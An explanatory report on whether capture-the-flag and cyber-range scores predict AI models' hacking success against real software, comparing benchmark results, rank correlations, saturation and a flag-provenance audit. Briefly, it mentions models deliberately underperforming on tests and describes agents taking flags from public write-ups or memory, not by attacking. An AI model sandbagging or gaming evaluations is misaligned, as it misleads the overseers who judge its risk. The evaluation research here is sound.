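# Capture-the-flag and cyber-range scores compared with AI performance against real software targets

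## What are capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and real targets?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle built to be solvable. The solver has to recover a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately weak program or server. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an attacker can attempt a multi-step break-in. Security professionals have long trained on both, and in recent years researchers have also used them to measure how well AI models can hack. A real target is software, a device or a network built for use rather than for testing.

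The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI moved from questions in a chat window to CTF tasks and then to ranges, making its tests harder because the models kept improving. Meanwhile, other groups had models work on real code. It is hard to tell whether success on CTF tasks and ranges predicts success on real code, because a test can differ from reality in several ways at once.

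In nearly all of these tests, the model works as an agent. A scaffold, the program around the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can run commands, read the output and try again.

### From flaw to flag

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider make the software do something its owners never intended. For example, a guestbook program might reserve memory for a twenty-letter name and, directly after it, store whether the visitor is the administrator. If the programmer forgot to check the length of the name, that missing check is a vulnerability, and it can remain in the program for years without harming anyone.

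A visitor pastes in a whole page of text. It runs past the end of the space and overwrites whatever lies behind, and the program crashes. The page of text is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability. It proves that the flaw exists, but the visitor gains nothing from the crash. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to gain something. Here it would be an input that changes the note and leaves the program running, so that the guestbook treats the visitor as the administrator and opens the administrator's page. If the guestbook is a CTF task, the flag is on that page.

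The grader then compares the submitted string with the correct one. This automatic check that an attack worked, called a success oracle, is much of the reason testers like the format, according to Ghanem's (2025) talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The check records only success or failure, so AISI also reads the logs to see how far an agent got.

Software in use has better protection than the guestbook. A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit. Examples are a secret value in memory that reveals an overwrite, a memory layout that changes at random, and a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who controls it does not control the whole machine. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation under these conditions as a gradual process. The attacker starts with a small error, perhaps a few bytes written past the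 end of a buffer, uses it to gain the ability to read or write memory freely, gets past one mitigation after another, and only then does real damage. In the guestbook, getting from a crash to an exploit takes little extra work. For a browser engine, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) counts 16 separately measurable abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

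A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when somebody finds or uses it. It becomes an N-day once it has been disclosed or patched, but it still threatens systems that haven't been updated. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### From the puzzle to the live network

The instructions for a CTF task name the target and the goal, and the agent succeeds by finding the flag. A route to the flag certainly exists because the task's author built one. Most of the surroundings of a real attack are missing. Ghanem describes a typical task as a handful of containers (isolated packages of software), almost always running Linux, on a flat network where every machine can connect to every other, with few false trails and rarely a monitoring system that might catch the intruder. Tedious reconnaissance is also rare, because players wouldn't enjoy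 it. The agent's computation may be limited, but no one fixes the vulnerability while it works.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, adds that real attackers face ambiguity, whereas CTF players are given an objective. It also warns of contamination: because players publish their solutions, a test's answers may be in the training data or within the agent's reach. Some contests do include an opponent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the usual collections of independent puzzles from attack-and-defence CTFs, in which each team protects its own services while attacking everyone else's. The paper presents its benchmark as the first to test AI agents systematically in attack-and-defence CTFs.

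On a cyber range, the agent has to find its way through a network. AISI describes its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attacks. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, so it doesn't have to break in. A guaranteed route still exists, but it may take dozens of steps, and something learnt on one machine may matter only much later on another. Ghanem's team moved from containers to full virtual machines on dedicated servers so that they could include Windows machines, firewalls and separate network zones. AISI's ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Some testers have begun to add defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares defended exercises with static ones, including a simulated technology company with about 20 machines in seven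 network segments. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for active defenders in such tests.

Reproducing a known CVE means leaving the toy program for real code. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, give the agent a real project's source as it stood before the repair, together with a short description of the flaw, and ask for a PoC. Such a project can have thousands of files and millions of lines, nearly all of them irrelevant to the flaw. The oracle is a crash detector: the PoC must crash the old version and must not crash the repaired one. The agent therefore knows that a flaw exists and roughly what it is. How much it knows is the hint condition, which CyberGym varies over four levels:

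- the code alone, with no description of any flaw;
- the code and the description, which is the standard setting;
- in addition, a trace of where in the program the crash happens;
- in addition, the patch and the repaired code.

CyberGym tasks end once the agent triggers a crash. ExploitGym gives the agent an input that already causes the crash and asks for an exploit that retrieves a flag, which can only be reached by running unauthorised code. ExploitBench provides the patch but no proof of concept, and leaves all the browser engine's mitigations on. In both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the agent can be sure that a flaw exists, but not always that it can be used to gain full control. Some of ExploitGym's tasks use bugs that people had already exploited, whereas a crash found by automated testing may not be exploitable.

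A planted vulnerability is a flaw that test designers insert into software on purpose. The largest test using such flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which held its final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed its design from the organisers' records and the finalists' code. The organisers chose 24 open-source projects, ranging from an image library of 16,000 lines to a network analyser of 4.9 million. They wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the flaws could not have been in any system's training data. The flaw could be anywhere in the project in some challenges, while in others it lay within a recent change to the code, which greatly narrows the search. Every scored challenge came with small test programs that feed input into the project.

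Unlike most tests, AIxCC gave fewer points for later submissions, down to half at the last minute. Wrong submissions lowered the total score. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, so a system could not assume there was one to find. Entrants did not have to build an exploit or get past a defender. They could prove a vulnerability with an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, and a repair earned more points than a proof.

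In an open search of current software, the agent receives little more than the code or the running system, and no one knows in advance whether there is a flaw to find. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran their agents this way across 431 open-source projects. They still used a crash detector to confirm findings, which limited the search to flaws it could detect. Configuration and logic flaws need another check, often a person's judgement. In an example from AISI, frontier models found a misconfiguration in a cloud system that took five independent steps to exploit and that routine review would probably have missed.

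A discovery of this kind is direct evidence of skill, but it is a poor way to measure it. The testing company Irregular points out that results vary with the choice of software, the timing, the operator and luck. Once a finding is public, nobody can use it again as a fresh test. With *FrontierCyber*, Irregular tries to get comparable results on real systems. The company sets up actual phones, routers, databases and services with their defences in place, fixes the starting position and the objective, and hides a flag that appears only when the agent reaches the objective. It doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route, so nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, and Irregular has to estimate the difficulty and correct the estimate after the runs.

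A live network has no test designer, so the attacker must choose a target and get in without knowing whether a way through exists. Ghanem describes attacking a corporate network as an open-ended exploration, where a series of vulnerabilities may lead nowhere and the intruder must avoid being noticed throughout. Administrators also install updates during the attack. Success can also be unclear, because an intruder who has copied a database must still work out whether it contains anything valuable.

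These settings are difficult in different ways. A CTF task requires a complete attack on a small target, while CyberGym requires only a crash in a very large codebase. AIxCC also uses large codebases and adds time pressure and false leads, but it doesn't require an exploit. A model can therefore do well in one setting and badly in another for reasons that have little to do with realism, so anyone comparing results on a test with results on a real target has to work out which differences mattered.

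### The test suites

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, 19 of which introduce benchmarks. The table describes eleven suites relevant to the comparison with real targets. "Bounties" are rewards companies pay to people who report flaws, and V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

| Suite | What the agent faces | What counts as success | Source |
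|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Puzzles in a container, over many turns of commands and output | Flag | He and colleagues |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 puzzles from the CSAW competitions | Flag | He and colleagues |
| Cybench | 40 competition puzzles, ranked by the time the first human solver needed | Flag | He and colleagues |
| AISI tasks and ranges | Puzzles at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert; ranges such as The Last Ones (a corporate network) and Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Flag; steps completed | AISI |
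| CVE-Bench | 40 known flaws in web applications | Exploit | He and colleagues |
| BountyBench | 40 web-application bounties | Detection, exploit and patch, each as a separate task | Lee and Brumley |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects | Crash in the old version only | Wang, Shi and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, mitigations on | Up to 16 graded abilities, ending in code execution | Lee and Brumley |
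| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Flag, plus a check that the agent used the intended flaw | Wang, Schiller and colleagues |
| AIxCC | 63 flaws, mostly planted, in real C and Java projects | Triggering input, patch, and correct reports | Zhang and colleagues |
| FrontierCyber | Real devices, services, databases and networks, no planted flaw | Flag at a fixed objective; partial progress recorded | Irregular |

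The newer suites were built largely because the older ones had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separated them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported that several companies were building benchmarks of realistic attacks for this reason, including FrontierCyber.

### Why the comparison matters

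Attacking someone else's network without permission is a crime, and even an authorised attack takes experts and time. A CTF suite runs and grades itself automatically. Developers therefore tend to start with tests that take less work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a common sequence: developers compare the new model with one already judged safe, then test for particular skills an attacker would need, and simulate a whole attack only if the earlier results are inconclusive.

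The decisions that follow, however, concern real targets. Meta's safety framework has a threshold for automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, and OpenAI's refers to operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The Forum's members cite benchmarks including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym in their reports on models, but none of these three contains a defended network.

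A test used this way is a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for success against real targets. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a paper with co-authors from AISI, sets out the reasoning in full. It starts from a possible harm, such as a model raising a person without security training to the level of an apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then choose CTF tasks that require the same skills and set a pass mark. If the model scores below the mark, they infer that it cannot enable the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the same structure for dangerous capabilities in general. The argument depends on the assumption that a model that fails the tasks would also be unable to enable the harm in the real world. Developers rely on this kind of evidence when they decide which safeguards a model needs.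 They can also conclude that a model does have dangerous capabilities, as when OpenAI classed its model Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability in September 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

A proxy can fail in two directions. One is a miss, in which a model that can attack real targets gets a low score. The testers may have given the model a poor scaffold or too small a budget, the model may have refused or deliberately underperformed, or the test may have required something that a real attack does not. AISI allowed for this last possibility when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. The model had got stuck in the section that simulates ordinary office computing, so its failure did not prove that it was weak against industrial equipment.

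In a false alarm, a model that cannot attack real targets gets a high score. It may have seen the solution in training, or it may depend on the guaranteed route, the hint or the absence of anyone watching. A model that had memorised a write-up of the guestbook puzzle would capture that flag every time but might fail on a guestbook with a different mistake.

Missing a dangerous capability and raising a false alarm are errors that call for different evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated capability as a lower bound, since the system can do at least what it has just done. A failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result. Even the lower bound holds securely only for tasks of the same kind. A score on a standard set of questions predicts the score on further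 questions from that set, but predicting performance against a company's network requires separate evidence. A miss may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while a false alarm may lead it to withhold a useful model from the people who repair software.

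## Do models that score higher on capture-the-flag tasks also do better against real software?

Models that score higher on CTF tasks generally do better against real software too. When testers have run the same models on CTF tasks and on harder targets, the models have ranked in mostly the same order. But the gaps between them change a great deal. Two models that tie on a CTF suite can differ tenfold in how many exploits they build for real programs.

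The evidence is limited. A fair comparison needs to test the same models on both kinds of task, preferably with the same scaffold and budget, and few comparisons do this. Developers publish most of the figures, usually to compare a new model with its predecessor. Many of the harder tests also use already known flaws, so they are still proxies for performance against real targets, though better ones than capture-the-flag tasks.

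### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The most direct comparison is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers two successive OpenAI models on three suites. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks, the closest of the three suites to CTF puzzles. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan a multi-stage attack and recover from its mistakes. FrontierCyber has 226 objectives on real systems, none of which is guaranteed to be achievable.

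| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
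| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol in every row, so the Atomic Challenges ranked the two models correctly. They were much less useful for predicting performance on real systems. Sol averaged 85% on the short vulnerability tasks but solved 15% of FrontierCyber, while Astra averaged 100% on the same tasks and solved 38% of FrontierCyber.

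Part of the trouble is that a model already scoring 94% can gain at most six points. That ceiling doesn't explain the results on the evasion tasks, where both models failed about half the time. Astra gained only one point on those tasks while more than doubling its successes on real systems, so it must have improved at something other than evasion as Irregular tests it.

The improvement on CyScenarioBench was much closer to the improvement on FrontierCyber. Percentages are hard to compare when they start from different levels, so this comparison uses odds, the number of successes per failure. On CyScenarioBench, Sol's odds were about 0.37 and Astra's were about 1.44, or 3.9 times as high. On FrontierCyber, the odds rose by a factor of 3.5. The similarity is encouraging for tests that require long plans, but it comes from one pair of models and could be luck.

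Irregular's advance difficulty estimates only partly matched the models' results. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, from 14% to 17%, when it should have fallen. Astra did far better on the Easy challenges than on the rest, but it also solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. No model solved an Elite challenge, although there are only seven, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

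Small samples may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that models and people find different tasks difficult. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that models struggle with some of AISI's tasks that experts finish quickly, and easily complete others that experts find hard. CTF suites commonly sort their puzzles by human difficulty, so a model's success on the expert tier is weaker evidence than it seems of which real targets the model can successfully attack.

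### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested its models Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) on 35 of Cybench's 40 competition puzzles, omitting the rest for technical reasons. Both models solved all 35 on the first attempt. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the strongest models.

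On CyberGym, where models have to crash real programs through known flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. The gap is much wider in building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

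Opus 4.6's perfect Cybench score accurately reflected its ability to solve the puzzles, but Anthropic's internal tests at the time found that it almost never succeeded at developing exploits on its own. Treating a perfect score as evidence that a model could do so would therefore have raised a false alarm in February, but would have been correct in April.

CyberGym is better, but its reported scores also change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a score of 74% for Opus 4.6, following a correction in a later Anthropic system card. The correction cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9, although neither model changed.

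### Models from other laboratories

Both of those pairs come from a single developer, whose successive models probably share much of their training. Comparing models from different laboratories is a harder test of whether capture-the-flag scores predict performance against real software. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 narrow tasks and, separately, on cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the 32-step range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further from the narrow tasks to the range. It matched Opus 4.5 on the former but came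 in below Sonnet 4.5 on the latter, and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models even when it was new.

So both open models looked stronger on the narrow tasks than on the ranges. AISI is cautious about this result because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because it is unclear why a run stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The explanation hardly matters for the use of CTF scores, since a real attacker needs both the skill and the ability to follow a long plan.

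Results from the harder tests agree more closely with one another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 and well below the strongest American models on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

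Even here, the models' ranking carries over better than their absolute performance. Kimi K3 scored almost a third of the available marks on ExploitBench but never achieved code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in about 20. Yet Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated company in one of ten attempts. A model that can't finish an exploit against a hardened browser engine may still be able to compromise a weakly defended network if it starts from inside.

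### Putting a number on the agreement

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The usual version, Spearman's coefficient, uses only the models' ranks, not their scores. It is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides a small example, with figures for two benchmarks. CTF Archive is a set of 285 difficult CTF tasks. PortBench has no security content and tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

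| Model | CTF Archive | ExploitBench | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% (1st) | 40.7% (2nd) | 78.0% (2nd) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% (2nd) | 57.2% (1st) | 80.1% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% (3rd) | 38.1% (3rd) | 60.7% (3rd) |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% (4th) | 21.4% (4th) | 41.7% (4th) |

To compare CTF Archive with ExploitBench, take the difference between each model's two places, square it and add up the squares. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each move by one place and the other two stay put, so the sum is 2. With n models, the coefficient is

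1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For four models that gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

The rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement because it covers only four models. Of the 24 ways to order four models, four agree with the ExploitBench order at least this well, so a CTF suite unrelated to exploit building would score 0.8 or higher by chance one time in six. The two benchmarks disagree only on the order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and that disagreement is uncertain too. GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points on CTF Archive, where the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 if the errors in the two scores are independent. Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench by more than ten times the standard error.

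#### A narrow range of models

The coefficient also depends heavily on which models are included. Removing GLM-5.2 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5. Removing Opus 4.8 as well leaves only the two models that swap ranks between the two tests, so the coefficient becomes −1. Adding to the original four a fifth model too weak to do anything on either test would raise the coefficient to 0.9, but would add no evidence about how well CTF Archive separates strong models.

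A proxy can therefore look excellent across a wide range of models but be useless for comparing the few that matter. Developers' reports have the opposite bias because they typically compare two to four recent models of similar strength, where a small error is enough to change the order.

#### Saturation

A benchmark's ceiling can also hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 89%, 96%, 100% and 100% on Cybench, and 51%, 65%, 67% and 83% on CyberGym, respectively. If the top two models on Cybench are treated as tied, the rank correlation is about 0.95, but almost all of that agreement comes from the weaker models. Cybench couldn't separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, the only pair whose order was in doubt.

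Scores can saturate well below 100% because some tasks have faults that no skill can overcome. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and on advice from ExploitGym's developers it treats roughly 65% as the highest possible score in that suite's default setting. Near such a limit, the order of the models is mostly noise. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 gives an example from an internal test in which models look for flaws in fully patched open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. They went on to take full control of a program's execution 17, 13 and 4 times respectively. The three models were about level at finding flaws, so the rank correlation of −0.5 between the two measures doesn't show that finding flaws makes a model worse at exploiting them.

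Testers can postpone the problem by making a test artificially harder. AISI limits each of its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text) because its strongest models otherwise succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. With a far higher token limit, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three out of ten.

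Most labs have replaced their old tests instead. OpenAI dropped its CTF suite and CVE-Bench when it tested Astra, and Anthropic has dropped CyberGym. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025.

Models have only recently become good enough to produce many successes against real targets, and by then they had already reached the top of the common CTF suites. CTF scores have therefore stopped varying among the models for which a correlation would be most informative.

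### Is it hacking skill or general ability?

Even a high correlation across many models wouldn't show that CTF tasks measure the skill that real attacks require. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in a similar order.

In CAISI's figures, PortBench, which tests rewriting command-line tools and involves no hacking, ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. That is a rank correlation of 1, compared with 0.8 for the CTF suite. FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-standard science problems, also reaches 0.8. With only four models, these differences mean little, and they don't show that PortBench is a better test of hacking than the CTF suite. But the CTF suite doesn't match the ExploitBench ranking more closely than these tests of quite different skills, and it would need to do so to show that it measures something specific.

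Anthropic also attributes its models' security skills to general ability. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for Opus 5, a general-purpose model without specific cyber training. But Opus 5 improved at identifying flaws while remaining well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so general ability can't fully explain security skill.

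A more convincing test would hold general ability fixed by comparing models that program equally well but differ on CTF tasks, to see whether the one with the higher CTF score also does better against real software. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come close to this, with PortBench scores only two points apart. GPT-5.5 has the higher CTF score, but Mythos Preview is far better at building exploits, which is the opposite of what we would expect if CTF skill itself helped against real software. One pair of models can't settle the question, especially when the difference in their CTF scores may be noise.

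No one appears to have published a correlation matrix or factor analysis of scores across cyber suites, though both methods are old. A correlation matrix would show how closely scores on each suite track scores on every other. A factor analysis would estimate how many separate abilities are needed to explain the pattern. It might show one broad ability, or separate abilities for finding flaws, exploiting them and keeping up a long attack.

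Some analyses pool results from several test suites into one scale. Epoch AI combined about fifteen suites, from AISI's beginner puzzles to ExploitGym, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Many people had thought the two models were equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to saturated tests and partly to a confusion of versions, since some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Clark's *Import AI 452* describes another scale, which orders tasks from seven suites, including InterCode-CTF, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, by how long human experts need to complete them.

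CAISI uses item response theory, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and calculates the chance of success from the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. This is a sensible way to compare models evaluated on different tests. But the method assumes that one number can summarize cyber ability, so a smooth result isn't evidence for that assumption. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the scale using only its ExploitBench results, with a wider margin of error. If exploit building and network intrusion are partly separate skills, the estimate could be off by more than that margin.

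For some purposes, it may not matter whether a CTF score measures hacking skill or general ability. A score that only tracks general ability will still identify the stronger model as long as hacking skill improves along with it. It will fail when the two don't improve together, for example if a developer trains a model on large numbers of CTF puzzles or specialises it for exploiting browsers.

### The order and the size of the gap

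The comparisons so far give reasonable support for using capture-the-flag scores to judge which of two models is better against real targets, but very little for using them to judge how much better it is.

The table below expresses each gap between two models as a factor, which is the stronger model's odds of success divided by the weaker model's. A factor of 1 means no difference. The stronger model is the one that did better on the harder test.

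| Weaker and stronger model | Easier test | Factor | Harder test | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | 3.9 | FrontierCyber | 3.5 | Irregular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench, four attempts | 56 | Sandbox Bench | 17.5 | OpenAI |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | CyberGym | 2.4 | ExploitGym | 12.5 | *Section 3*; Cheng and colleagues |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | CTF Archive | 2.5 | ExploitBench | 1.1 | CAISI |
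| GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview | CTF Archive | 0.8 | ExploitBench | 1.9 | CAISI |
| Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Finding any flaw | 1.0 | Taking full control | 4.3 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's system card for Astra adds two new tests, SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench. In SRE-Bench, the model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges with a flag in each, like a CTF suite, but the targets are real software components and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra captured ten flags and Sol one, while OpenAI was retiring its ordinary CTF suite as too easy, so the flag format alone doesn't make a test easy.

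The table shows no consistent rate for converting gains on one test into gains on another. The gap in odds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is about five times as large on the harder test, while the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly disappears. Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench tasks, so close to the ceiling that one or two more failures would drastically change the factor of 56. Odds are also less suited to ExploitBench, whose scores count partial progress as well as finished attacks.

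Contamination can also distort the gap. Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench, and OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to get code execution. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the results as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the public version. Some of the drop may come from stricter scoring, because OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution, whereas the public score gives credit for intermediate steps. Astra led on both versions, but Sol's score fell from more than three quarters of Astra's to less than a third.

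Developers may skip further tests on a new model if it scores only slightly higher than one they have already judged safe. CyberMaterial reports that an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI offers to selected defenders, raised its CyberGym score only from 81.8% to 85.6%, but raised its ExploitGym score from 26% to 39.5%.

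## What does a captured flag prove?

A matching flag proves that the agent has the right string. It is weaker evidence that the agent exploited anything, because the grader gives the same mark however the agent got the flag. In the guestbook puzzle, the agent might overflow the name field, become administrator and read the flag, as the designer intended. It might instead find the flag in a readable file that the designer forgot to remove, remember it from a write-up in its training data, search for the write-up during the test, or guess.

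Some puzzles can also be solved legitimately without an attack. In a cryptography task, for example, an agent may work out the flag by reasoning about the files it has, without running anything. A human player would get full marks for the same solution.

### Tracing where each flag came from

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted these routes in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* using an auditing tool called CTF-ABACUS. They ran six models on 240 puzzles from four suites (Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and Cybench), for 1,435 attempts. Three models were American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2). All six used the D-CIPHER scaffold, in which a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents. An attempt counted as a failure if it reached $3 in model fees without capturing the flag.

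CTF-ABACUS works from the trace, the log of every command an agent ran and every response it got. It merges the logs of the planner and its helpers into one sequence. It then labels each step with the technique used and the stage of a standard penetration test, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting them.

The tool can read directly from the log where the flag first appeared and when the agent submitted it. Identifying the first step that actually exploited the target requires judgement, so a model does that part. A run counts as a genuine solve if the flag came from the target after such a step. If the flag came from the target without a prior exploit, the target had exposed it. When a flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person decided whether the agent had derived, remembered or guessed it.

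The agents recovered 1,056 correct flags. Some of the counts below follow from the paper's percentages.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation by reasoning, confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the target, with no exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall or outside lookup | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leak from the run's own context, guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

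The agents got about 84% of their flags by solving the challenges, and most of the rest were in plain view. The reviewers found only one lucky guess.

An exposed flag is partly a fault in the puzzle, but whether a model gets the flag without an attack also depends on the model. Of the 196 puzzles that at least one model solved, only five exposed the flag to all six models. In 40% of the 196, some models carried out an attack and others got the flag without one. Real intruders also look for passwords in readable files, so this shortcut has some value as a skill. But if the puzzle was meant to test whether the agent could break a cipher, the agent gets credit for breaking one when it didn't.

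#### Differences between the suites

The share of flags backed by an executed attack ranged from 62% to 87% and was lowest on Cybench. Cybench also had the largest share of flags with neither an attack nor a confirmed derivation, at 31.0%. The median model recovered a flag in only 36% of its Cybench runs, which seems odd given that Anthropic reported a perfect score for the older Opus 4.6.

The spending limit and faults in the set-up may each explain some of this. In one Cybench run, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target because the network failed to find its address, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and took the flag from a write-up. In an InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it had to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. The intended attack was impossible in both runs, so some of the shortcuts the audit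 found may come from this particular installation of the suites, and other testers might see fewer.

#### What happens to the scores

Counting only executed attacks lowers every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues give these figures as percentages, but they can't be proportional cuts. Flags without an executed attack make up 27% of the total, so a proportional cut would exceed 23% for at least one model.

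This standard is too strict, since it also removes the 115 derivations that people had confirmed. Counting them would shrink the average cut from about 20 points to about 12.

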